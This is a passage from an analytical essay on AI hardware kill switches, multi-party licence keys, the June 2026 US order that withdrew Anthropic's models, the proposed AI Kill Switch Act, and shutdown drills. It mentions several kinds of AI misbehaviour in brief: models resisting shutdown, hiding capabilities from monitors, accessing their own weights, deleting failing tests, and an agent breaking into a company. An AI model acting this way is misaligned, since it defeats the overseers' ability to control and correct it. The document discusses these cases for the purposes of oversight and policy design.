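Shared infrastructure has a similar effect on accidents. If the three allies use the same data centre and all go offline together 5% of the time, the chance of getting too few signatures under the 3-of-5 rule rises from 0.12% to 5%. It rises 400-fold under the 1-of-5 rule, but only to 0.0125%. It falls from 23% to 14% under the 5-of-5 rule, because fewer things can fail separately.

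Authorities that are not allies can still fail together if they use the same software. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to approve large transfers. The thieves had tampered with the web page that showed the approvers what they were signing, so they all unknowingly authorised the theft. Licensing authorities that shared a signing program would be open to the same attack.

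None of these percentages gives the chance of a political shutdown, because governments don't refuse licences at random. A buyer has to judge which authorities would side with each other in a dispute and count each such group as one. A scheme could build in this grouping by requiring signatures from different blocs, but the list of blocs stored in the chips might become outdated, since alliances may change while the chips are in use.

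### What the FlexHEG papers propose

The FlexHEG papers of June 2025 treat licences and rule changes differently. Petrie and colleagues say a licence could require a signature from any one of a set of governments, from a majority of them, or from all of them. Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting abuse by accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that a chip would be disabled only if all of them refused.

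If one state's signature is enough to license a chip, buyers have strong protection, since a hospital's chips would stop only if every major state, including its own government's allies, refused to license them. Regulators have little control, because any one of the states can keep any chip running. Aarne and Petrie describe elsewhere in the paper how a government might report chips as missing while using them in a secret data centre. Other states would want proof that nobody had licensed those chips. Under a k-of-n rule, n − k + 1 authorities would have to prove that they hadn't signed a licence, and if one signature is enough, all of them would. Aarne and Petrie think that proving a key-holder did not sign an update would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the key. Proving that nobody signed a licence would be just as demanding unless chips accepted only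 logged licences.

Changes to the rules that chips enforce would be much harder to make. Aarne and Petrie's basic plan has three parts:

- **Unanimous changes.** Every approver must sign a new version of the rules. An approver is a major state or a group of states whose public key goes into the guarantee processor when the device is assembled.
- **Expiry.** Each version lasts for a set time, such as three months, after which an outdated chip locks or falls back to its baseline ruleset. Early versions might last only a month, so that approvers could correct mistakes quickly.
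- **Extensions.** A smaller group, such as a majority of the approvers, can extend the current version if they can't all agree on a new one.

With three approvers, changing the rules requires all three signatures, so any one approver can block a change. Extending the rules requires two signatures, so it takes two approvers to block an extension. Petrie and Aarne would also allow different thresholds for different changes. Replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while adjusting a number within a preset range might need a smaller majority.

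Requiring unanimity makes it difficult for one group to use the rules for its own political ends. It also lets the approver least worried about AI decide how strict the rules can become. Each additional approver strengthens the protection against abuse but slows the response to new dangers.

### Hard cases

#### One approver holds the others hostage

An approver could refuse to sign any new version until the others met an unrelated demand. Without extensions, every chip in the scheme would lock or fall back to limited work within three months. Aarne and Petrie think this would be especially dangerous if the approver had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips, because then only the other states' chips would stop.

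Extensions remove most of this threat. If there are three approvers, the other two can keep extending the current version for as long as the dispute lasts. But the third can still block every change, including security fixes. If its engineers have found a flaw that lets them escape the rules, it has a strong reason to block the fix. Requiring fewer approvals for security fixes would help, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a security fix, and a hostile majority could hide a new restriction inside a supposed one.

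Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto. AI development would then go ahead only with the consent of all the main powers. The veto would be easier to tolerate if it applied only to chips used for research, not to those running everyday services.

#### A majority turns on one state

If two of three states must sign an extension to keep the chips running, two of them can refuse until the third gives in. Their own chips would stop too, unless they signed an extension in private and installed it only in their own data centres. The chips could prevent this by rejecting any extension without proof that it is in a public log, since the third state could then copy it from the log. That wouldn't help if the two states refused to sign at all and were willing to let their own chips stop.

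A scheme that decides rule changes by majority vote is more dangerous still. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a majority that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one state. Their remedy is for every major state to insist on enough votes to block a change. If a change needs k of n votes, blocking it takes n − k + 1 votes, not the n − k they give. For example, if a change needs seven votes out of ten, a state with three votes can't stop the other seven, so it needs four. Only two states can have four votes each, so a third major power that wanted a veto would have to demand a threshold of eight, at which three votes are enough to block. As more states gain a veto, the scheme gets closer to requiring unanimity, and any of them can block new rules until the others meet its demands.

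Another remedy is a ratchet, which lets the rules become more permissive but never stricter. A scheme can come close to this by making updates optional, since owners will install only those that benefit them. A ratchet has a serious drawback for regulators, who could neither respond to a newly discovered danger nor make owners fix a faulty lock. It would suit a scheme that began with very strict rules, perhaps after a major accident, and relaxed them over time.

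#### An approver secretly extends the old rules

If one signature is enough for an extension, an approver can agree to stricter rules in public and then secretly extend the old version for some of its own data centres. Chips there have no way of knowing that a newer version exists. Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies, each with a gap:

1. Requiring more approvers to sign an extension makes cheating harder but brings back the danger of a group that refuses to extend.
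2. Chips could attest to the version they are running and reject a return to older ones. A government could still claim that some chips had gone missing, which would excuse them from reporting.
3. Approvers could keep their signing keys in guarantee processors that number or date every signature and refuse to sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

Backups would complicate the numbering idea, because two devices with the same key could each issue a signature numbered 12, one for the new rules and one for the old. To prevent this, the devices would have to share a single count, but an approver who wanted to cheat could try to disconnect them from each other.

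#### Small states have no vote

A scheme with only a few powerful approvers gives other countries little reason to cooperate. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver. These states would need their own voting rule. If 20 states formed one approver and needed 14 votes to sign, any seven could block a rule change for the whole world. Six or fewer objectors would be outvoted, so a small state with an unusual interest would still have no protection of its own.

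For licences, small states would be better off under the one-signature rule, because they could ask any of the major states for help. But if only one major state is willing to sign, it can set its own terms.

### Who could hold a key

Petrie recommends that several independent parties sign licences jointly, and that different batches of chips use different keys to limit the damage if a key is stolen. The parties need not all be states.

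Giving a chip maker one of the keys adds little protection, because a maker that signs the firmware can already change a licence check in it. Its home government may also be able to tell the maker how to use its key, just as a US order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. A buyer should therefore count a maker and its government as one authority unless the law prevents the government from giving such orders.

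The buyer could hold a key too, but it would always sign for its own chips. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a buyer with one of the keys would need only two of the other four authorities to sign. If one signature were enough, the buyer could license itself and the switch would be useless. A buyer's key makes more sense for approving firmware updates, where the buyer has a reason to refuse.

A court could hold a key with a narrow purpose, such as keeping a chip running for 30 days while the court hears a dispute. Judges would not have to approve routine renewals, and a regulator might tolerate an override that expires. But the court would belong to one country, and a foreign buyer might not trust it in a case against that country's government.

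An independent body, such as an international agency or a non-profit organisation, has less to gain from disabling a rival's chips. But it needs money, staff and premises, and whoever supplies them has some influence over it. Aarne and Petrie mention that large multinational companies might also negotiate for a vote. These companies' interests would often match those of a chip buyer or a home government.

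#### Replacing a key-holder

Authorities may merge, lose their independence or cease to exist while the chips are still running. If each has a separate key, the chip needs a list of public keys, and replacing or removing an authority means changing that list, which is impossible when the keys are fixed in the silicon.

A threshold signature avoids this problem by dividing one private key into n shares. Any k holders can use their shares to produce a single ordinary signature without assembling the whole key, so the chip needs only one public key. The holders can also create new shares for a different group without changing the public key. But any k of the old shares would still work together, and former holders can't prove that they have destroyed every copy. Most threshold signatures also don't show which holders took part, so an owner whose chips had stopped would need separate records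 to find out who had refused.

#### Evidence of independence

Several kinds of evidence would make it more believable that two authorities will never act together, though no test can prove it. Each key-holder could publish who funds it, who appoints its leaders and which governments can give it orders. An auditor could confirm that the holders use different buildings, networks, signing devices and software. Unannounced drills could show whether each can still sign when another's systems are down.

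It is hard to tell from past decisions whether authorities are independent. Two authorities that have signed the same million routine renewals may still be independent, since any reasonable authority would have signed them. Disputed requests reveal more, but there may be very few. To stop one authority from copying another, each could publish a hash of its decision and reasons before any of them reveals its decision. This wouldn't expose authorities that had agreed on their decisions beforehand.

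### How shared keys have worked in practice

The best-known example of shared key custody is the root key of the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numeric addresses. Computers that check the system's signatures ultimately depend on this one key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices that are never connected to a network.

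Ondřej Filip, one of the key-holders, describes two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, each with seven volunteer officers from the technical community. At least three officers must attend each signing ceremony. Another seven people hold shares for recovering the key after a disaster. *Trusted Community Representatives*, from IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, lists 14 current officers from 13 countries, and only one is American. Anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary PTI, or Verisign, the company that manages the everyday signing keys, is ineligible.

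The officers hold physical keys to the boxes and safes that contain the equipment, and they watch while ICANN staff follow a script, as another key-holder explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). They don't sign anything themselves. ICANN streams the ceremony live, and IANA's *DNSSEC Information* links to scripts, audit logs, photographs and third-party audits. These measures make it hard to use the key in secret. A chip buyer could reasonably ask any licensing authority for the same safeguards.

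The ceremonies are weaker evidence that shared custody prevents a political shutdown. Both sites are in the United States, so one government could stop a ceremony even though the officers come from 13 countries. The APNIC article warns that government restrictions on access could stop officers from other regions doing their job, and it suggests adding sites elsewhere, perhaps near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore.

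ICANN also has time to recover from problems. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that the ceremony of April 30, 2026 approved keys for the quarter beginning in July, which left two months to spare. A broken safe lock once delayed a ceremony by two days. A similar delay would be much more serious for chips that need new licences every day.

A licence scheme could still copy the two levels of keys. Every three months, several authorities would meet to sign a temporary key, which a staffed office would use to sign daily licences. Chips would check both signatures. The office could wrongfully refuse licences between meetings, so the authorities might approve several offices in different countries and let a chip use any of them. A thief would then need only one office's key to run chips illicitly, but the key would expire within three months. This arrangement would not work with Petrie's main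 design for security blocks, which recognise only the keys built into them.

When every authority must take part, one lost key share can block the whole process. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, divided the key for its 2025 leadership election among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the result. One trustee lost their share, so nobody could recover the outcome and the association had to annul the election, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers had evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

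The association held another vote. The owner of chips with a fixed 3-of-3 rule could not recover this way, because one lost key would stop the chips permanently. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the association chose a 2-of-3 rule for future elections. Its elections can now survive the loss of one key, but two trustees who collude can read the votes.

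This was a mistake by an expert, and other key-holders may be less careful. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) write that people entrusted with election keys rarely understand their responsibilities clearly. Any authority that holds a licence key would need trained staff and regular practice, including practice at refusing.

### How detailed the designs are

In April 2026, Ansari found that researchers had proposed sharing the authority to disable chips among several jurisdictions but had not designed this in detail. Ansari also found no prototype for multi-party approval of training runs, and no settled answer on how to manage the keys, choose the signatories or handle one who doesn't respond. That assessment is fair to the FlexHEG papers. Aarne and Petrie work through rule changes in some depth, and their extensions partly deal with an approver who doesn't respond, but they write little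 more than a sentence about sharing licences.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include kill switches. The comparison covers technical feasibility and deliberately leaves out institutions and sovereignty, so it doesn't address who would have to agree before anyone used the switches.

A month later, *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) did propose a detailed way to decide, but for a single AI agent rather than a country's chips. People affected by the agent contribute money or credits for or against letting it run. Each side's score is calculated by adding the square roots of its contributions and squaring the total, which favours many small contributors over one large one. If five supporters give 4 each, their score is (5 × 2)² = 100. One opponent who gives 36 scores only 36,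 so the agent may run even though the supporters gave just 20 in total. The agent then receives a signed licence for a limited amount of computing. It needs a larger margin of support to start than to continue, which prevents it from switching on and off whenever opinion shifts slightly.

Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from their scheme, so it doesn't suit the emergencies that motivate most proposals for an off-switch. The scheme also depends on whoever holds the key that signs the licence, because a key-holder who disliked the result of the vote could refuse to sign. Chandra and colleagues suggest giving the key to a group of stakeholder representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent, but don't work out how any of these would operate.

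## What government shutdown orders must disclose and who can challenge them

When a government can shut down a hosted model by ordering the company to turn it off, the developer and its customers depend on what the law requires the government to disclose and on who can ask a court to overturn the order.

### What a fair order would disclose

To judge whether a shutdown order is lawful and carry it out accurately, a company needs to know:

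- **The legal ground.** Which law gives the government this power, and which of its conditions the government believes apply.
- **The evidence.** What the model did or could do, who tested it, and enough detail for the company to repeat the test. If some evidence is secret, the company should get a summary and a judge should see the rest.
- **The scope.** Which models, users and countries the order covers, and whether the company's engineers may keep using the model to fix it.
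- **The duration.** When the order ends, and what the company could do to end it sooner.
- **The route of appeal.** Who can challenge the order, where and by when, and whether it stays in force in the meantime.

Customers need to know the scope and likely duration of a shutdown to decide whether to wait or switch suppliers. They also need at least a general reason for it. If a model has a security flaw, for example, a bank may have to recheck code that the model has already written.

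The company must also be able to confirm that an order is genuine, because a forged one could do as much damage. Officials could sign orders digitally and publish a hash of each in a transparency log.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported letting governments block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that the order it had just received did not meet that standard.

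### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving foreign nationals access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without a licence from his department. Mythos 5 has powerful hacking abilities, and Fable 5 is a version with safeguards meant to keep the public from using those abilities. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

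#### What the letter explained

Commerce acted under export control law, using an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but restricted access for foreign nationals from every country.

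News agencies that saw the letter described its reasoning differently. A Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026) said that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. A Reuters report, the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said that he mentioned a risk of use by foreign military intelligence. Both accounts can be right if Lutnick named a danger without giving supporting facts, which would also fit Anthropic's complaint that the letter lacked specific details.

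Officials gave Anthropic their evidence verbally. The company understood that they were worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too.

According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a much more alarming account. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Outsiders could not tell who was right without the test results, because Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the flaw and the administration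 had a political reason to exaggerate it.

The order applied "until further notice". *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) lists 12 questions that two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick on June 18. The members asked for the legal authority, the technical evaluations behind the decision, and whether unrestricted models had the same capability. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, what would lead Commerce to lift the requirement, and who would decide. A fair order would have answered most of these questions on the first day.

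#### How the order ended

Lutnick partly relented on June 26. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reports that a second letter let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 but did not exempt Fable 5, the public version. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as crediting Anthropic with committing to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating.

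On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls completely, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to DW, the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

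These statements don't make clear which risk had fallen in 18 days, or by how much. The promise about future models also went beyond the flaw that prompted the order. An official who can end a shutdown in return for wider promises can use it to bargain as well as to protect safety. That is a good reason to make the government state its conditions for lifting an order when it issues the order.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, gave some explanation of the order. He told a House committee that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler attributed the department's assessments to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kessler also said that no other department had to approve the letter imposing the licence requirement, whereas the State, Defense and Energy departments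 review applications for export licences.

CAISI had published reports on the models it tested, but officials had told it to pause them while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story described by Gizmodo. This left the public with no official test results to compare with either side's account.

### Who could challenge the June order

Anthropic complied and negotiated. A developer may hesitate to sue a department whose goodwill it will need for its next model, so customers' ability to sue matters too.

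One customer, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

Legion's main argument was that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Export law restricts the "release" of technology to foreigners, and someone who uses a hosted model receives only its answers, never its weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay finds it a considerable stretch to call this a release, and notes that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can use a model's answers to train a copy, a practice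 called distillation. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face, but pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

Even a strong argument is hard to bring before a judge, because the export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on court review of government agencies. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, not just that its decision was unreasonable.

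An informal request is even harder to challenge. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive told staff about plans for a limited release. Customers who had to wait had no order to read or appeal. A disclosure law that covered only formal orders would encourage officials to make informal requests instead.

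### The unpublished testing framework

The June executive order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers let the government examine advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished it around August 1 but did not publish it, so developers' customers have not seen its rules. The framework is not itself a shutdown order, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they don't follow it.

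Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed at the White House, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The Next Web reported that the tests for hacking ability and the threshold for coverage are classified. An official said the framework itself was not classified, but that this didn't mean the White House would "broadcast" it.

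Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued on September 1 to obtain the secret US AI evaluation framework, its legal basis and the names of participating companies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government handed over 132 pages that month, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

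On October 30 the government refused to release the key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. They include the seven-page framework, dated July 31. One exemption the government claimed for the framework covers classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August, though someone may have classified all or part of the document later.

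The government has a good reason to keep its exact tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers might learn which abilities to look for. That doesn't justify hiding a shutdown order's legal basis, who makes the decision or how a company can contest it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026. It would give the Department of Homeland Security explicit power to order shutdowns. The sponsors said in their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June.

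At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before this Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

#### Companies and incidents

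The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. A company would be covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The department would update these definitions every year, so the bill could later cover smaller companies without another vote in Congress.

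Homeland Security could issue an emergency order only after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
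3. The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from the means of monitoring it or shutting it down.
4. Control is lost because the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The fourth category is much broader than the second because it requires no actual harm. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. Homeland Security could call that an incident, and the main limit on its response would be the requirement that any order be "proportionate".

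The categories may also be too narrow for the cases that inspired the bill. The sponsors claim that it addresses both the June dispute and a July incident in which an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But the jailbreak of Fable 5 doesn't clearly fit any category, because the model did what a user asked and Anthropic knew of no resulting harm. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so it may not fit either. The department could reply that an agent attacking another company's live systems is no longer part of a test, and the bill's definition of red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) does require a controlled environment. A court might have to settle the question during an emergency.

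#### From the order to the audit

Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving essential work to a backup or an earlier version, but it would not have to adopt any of them. It would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

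An incident and an order would proceed as follows:

1. The company reports the incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
2. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Their agreement is not necessary.
3. The Secretary issues an order.
4. The company carries it out and preserves the model's weights and operating records. It also tells operators and users about the order and how it might affect them, "to the extent practicable".
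5. The company confirms that it has complied.
6. The department checks this through an audit, operating data, an inspection or another forensic review.
7. The Secretary sends Congress a report naming the company, the incident that the department found and each action it ordered.

Fifteen days is a long time for a system that is out of control, so in an emergency the department would have to learn of the problem some other way.

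A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger penalty could also apply to a company that obeyed the order but failed to notify its users, because that duty is in the same part of the bill. A company that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum penalty would be nearly 15 times that amount. Few companies that size would defy an order while contesting it.

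Another clause could weaken the shutdown requirement. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a software fault prevented a shutdown, the company might therefore owe nothing, even if the model had kept running for weeks.

#### Appeals

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which would remain in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

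If the Secretary issued an order at noon on March 1, the company would have to petition by noon on March 3. It would get an answer by March 8, and no answer by then would count as a denial. The company could go to court until April 30, but the court would have no deadline to rule. A shutdown as long as Anthropic's would end on March 19, possibly before any judge had considered the order. Federal appeals courts can generally pause an agency's order while they review it, and the bill doesn't remove that power. But the company would have to persuade the judges that it needed urgent relief.

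The person who issued the order would decide the first appeal, so this step is mainly useful for correcting obvious mistakes. Even that might be difficult, because the company could have only two days to write its petition, and the bill doesn't require the Secretary to give it any reasons or evidence.

| Party | What it would learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | The company's account of the incident; confirmation that it obeyed; the audit's findings | Within 15 days of the company becoming aware; as soon as practicable after the order; no deadline for the audit |
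| The company | What it must do; the result of its petition | When the order arrives; within five days of petitioning, though possibly only through silence |
| Customers and users | That an order exists and how it might affect them | As soon as practicable, perhaps after the model has stopped |
| Congress | The incident found, the actions ordered and the company's name | No deadline |
| The appeals court | Both sides' arguments | Only if the company files within 60 days |
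| The public | Nothing for certain | No date |

Only the company could use these appeals. A hospital or software firm that lost the model would have to bring a separate lawsuit, as Legion did, and a judge might dismiss it. In *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that consumers could not challenge government orders on milk prices, partly because Congress had given milk handlers a special way to challenge them. Homeland Security could make the same argument about an AI company's customers. A customer would be in an even weaker position if the department singled out its account for suspension, because the developer may have little reason to spend money defending one user.

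#### Gaps in the text

An emergency order would last until the department lifted it, and the bill has no test for when the department must do so. If the company fixed the fault after three months, both appeal deadlines would have passed and it would have no formal right to ask for a new decision. The bill could fix this by making an order lapse after, say, 14 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

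There is no deadline for the report to Congress, so the Secretary could send it a year later without clearly breaking the law. Requiring a short notice within two days and a full report within 30 would give Congress time to intervene.

Customers would learn that an order existed, but not whether the problem was a dangerous flaw, a misbehaving agent or a dispute over paperwork. A one-paragraph public explanation would usually reveal little that could help an attacker, and the department could delay publishing it when it would reveal more.

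Neither the company nor its customers would receive compensation under the bill, even if a court later found the order unlawful. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the bill has raised concerns about business continuity.

**Secrecy of companies' reports.** Nonpublic information that companies submit would be permanently exempt from federal, state and local freedom-of-information laws. Some protection makes sense, because companies will report faults more openly if competitors can't read the details. But the exemption would cover incident reports long after the companies had fixed the faults, and these reports may be the main evidence for an order. The exemption wouldn't cover the department's own orders and findings, but the dispute over the testing framework shows that an agency can use other exemptions to withhold documents it wrote itself.

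Critics of the bill have focused instead on the security risks that mandatory switches create. An opinion article in CyberScoop and the Washington Examiner article both raise this concern. The objection is weaker for hosted models than for chips, because developers can already cut off access to hosted models, and officials would only order them to do so without controlling the switch themselves. It would be stronger if the department's later rules required a standard mechanism that outsiders could operate.

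### Court approval and emergency speed

Developers and customers would be safest if a judge had to approve every shutdown order in advance. The government would then have to write down its evidence before anyone lost access. Judges can examine secret evidence in private, so secrecy needn't prevent this.

The disadvantage of asking a judge first is delay, and how much that matters depends on the incident. If a model is copying its own weights to outside computers, an hour could be too long. A known weakness that nobody has yet exploited is less urgent. According to Sacks, officials had time in June to ask Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model before they sent the letter. They probably also had time to ask a judge, since US courts can approve urgent search warrants by telephone.

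US law already has ways to act first and involve a court soon afterwards. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent but must apply to a special court within seven days. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days. A shutdown order could similarly take effect at once and lapse after seven days unless a judge confirmed it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, an order stays in force if the Secretary does nothing.

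The Constitution might require something similar. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to ban a film must promptly go to court and prove that it is not protected speech. Nobody knows whether the same rule applies to AI. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections anyway.

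Court approval might protect companies less than it appears to. Judges rarely have the expertise to assess a jailbreak, and they often defer to the government on national security, as the appeals court did in September when it let the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Independent technical advisers with access to the secret evidence would help. Regulators reasonably worry that a slow court could let an order lapse while the model was still dangerous. A judge could prevent this by extending the order for a few days, with written reasons.

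Seven days is still a long time for a customer whose business depends on the model. The deadline could be shorter for orders that affect more people. For example, the government could have two days to justify withdrawing a widely used model and seven days to justify suspending a single account.

### Proving that a shutdown works

A regulator needs to know before an emergency that a company can carry out a shutdown order, and afterwards that it did. The AI Kill Switch Act mainly addresses the second need. Companies would have to maintain a shutdown capability, but the bill requires no drills, and its compulsory audit comes only after a company confirms that it has obeyed an order. The department would publish shutdown standards within 180 days, but these would be voluntary, so the first full test could be a real emergency.

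The June withdrawal was an unplanned test. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm, and Kahn had reported by 12:25 am that the models were off, so the shutdown took at most about seven hours. This is good evidence that a cooperative company can withdraw a hosted model within a day, but it doesn't show what would happen if a company refused or a model resisted.

In this case, Commerce wanted to exclude foreigners, but Anthropic could comply only by excluding everyone. Drills should therefore test milder measures, such as disabling one capability or suspending one kind of use, as well as the full shutdown. A company that has never practised these measures may have to turn off the whole model when an official asks for something narrower.

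#### What a drill would involve

A useful drill could have five steps:

1. Without warning, the regulator sends a signed order marked as a drill. The company confirms through a separate channel that it is genuine.
2. Staff shut down part of the service, such as one region, or a model that few customers use.
3. Test accounts run by outsiders keep sending requests and record when the last answer arrives.
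4. Staff check everywhere else the model might still be running.
5. They restore the service and record how long that took.

The fourth step could easily go wrong, because a popular model runs in many places. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reported that when Anthropic's models returned in July, access also had to resume through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A shutdown has to reach all of these, as well as employees' internal tools and jobs waiting in a queue. Even then, ordinary programs that an AI agent has launched on other computers can keep running after the model stops.

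A few successful drills prove less than they seem to. Suppose a shutdown system fails one time in ten. The chance that it passes four drills in a row is

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

so a company that ran one drill every three months would probably have a perfect record after a year. It would take 29 successes in a row to reduce the chance of being misled to below 5%, or more than seven years at that rate. Regulators would learn faster from small weekly drills on parts of the system, with a full shutdown once or twice a year.

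None of these drills shows what would happen if the model tried to interfere. Companies can study that in an isolated environment by giving a model a reason and an opportunity to block its own shutdown. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, interference during structured testing would not count as an incident, so a company could look for this behaviour without risking an emergency order whenever it found it.

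#### Checking a real shutdown

After a real shutdown order, the quickest evidence of compliance is the company's telemetry, the automatic record of what its systems are doing, such as how many requests a model answers each second. If that count falls to zero everywhere, the model has probably stopped serving customers. But the company produces these figures itself, so the regulator should compare them with results from outside test accounts and records from the cloud providers. Power use is a poor guide because the company may immediately use the same chips to run another model.

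This evidence can show that customers have lost access, but not that every copy of the model has stopped. The bill requires the company to keep the weights, so it could still run the model privately. Inspectors could visit the company's declared data centres and check which model each group of machines has loaded. They could also seal the stored weights, or require two people from different organisations to unlock them. To find a copy in an undeclared data centre, they would need other evidence, such as chip sales records, cloud bills or a report from an employee.

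## Limiting the loss from a wrongful or accidental shutdown

Logs, shared keys and appeals make a wrongful shutdown less likely or easier to reverse, but a buyer who relies on them must still predict how an authoriser will behave years from now. That prediction matters less if the buyer's possible loss from a shutdown is limited.

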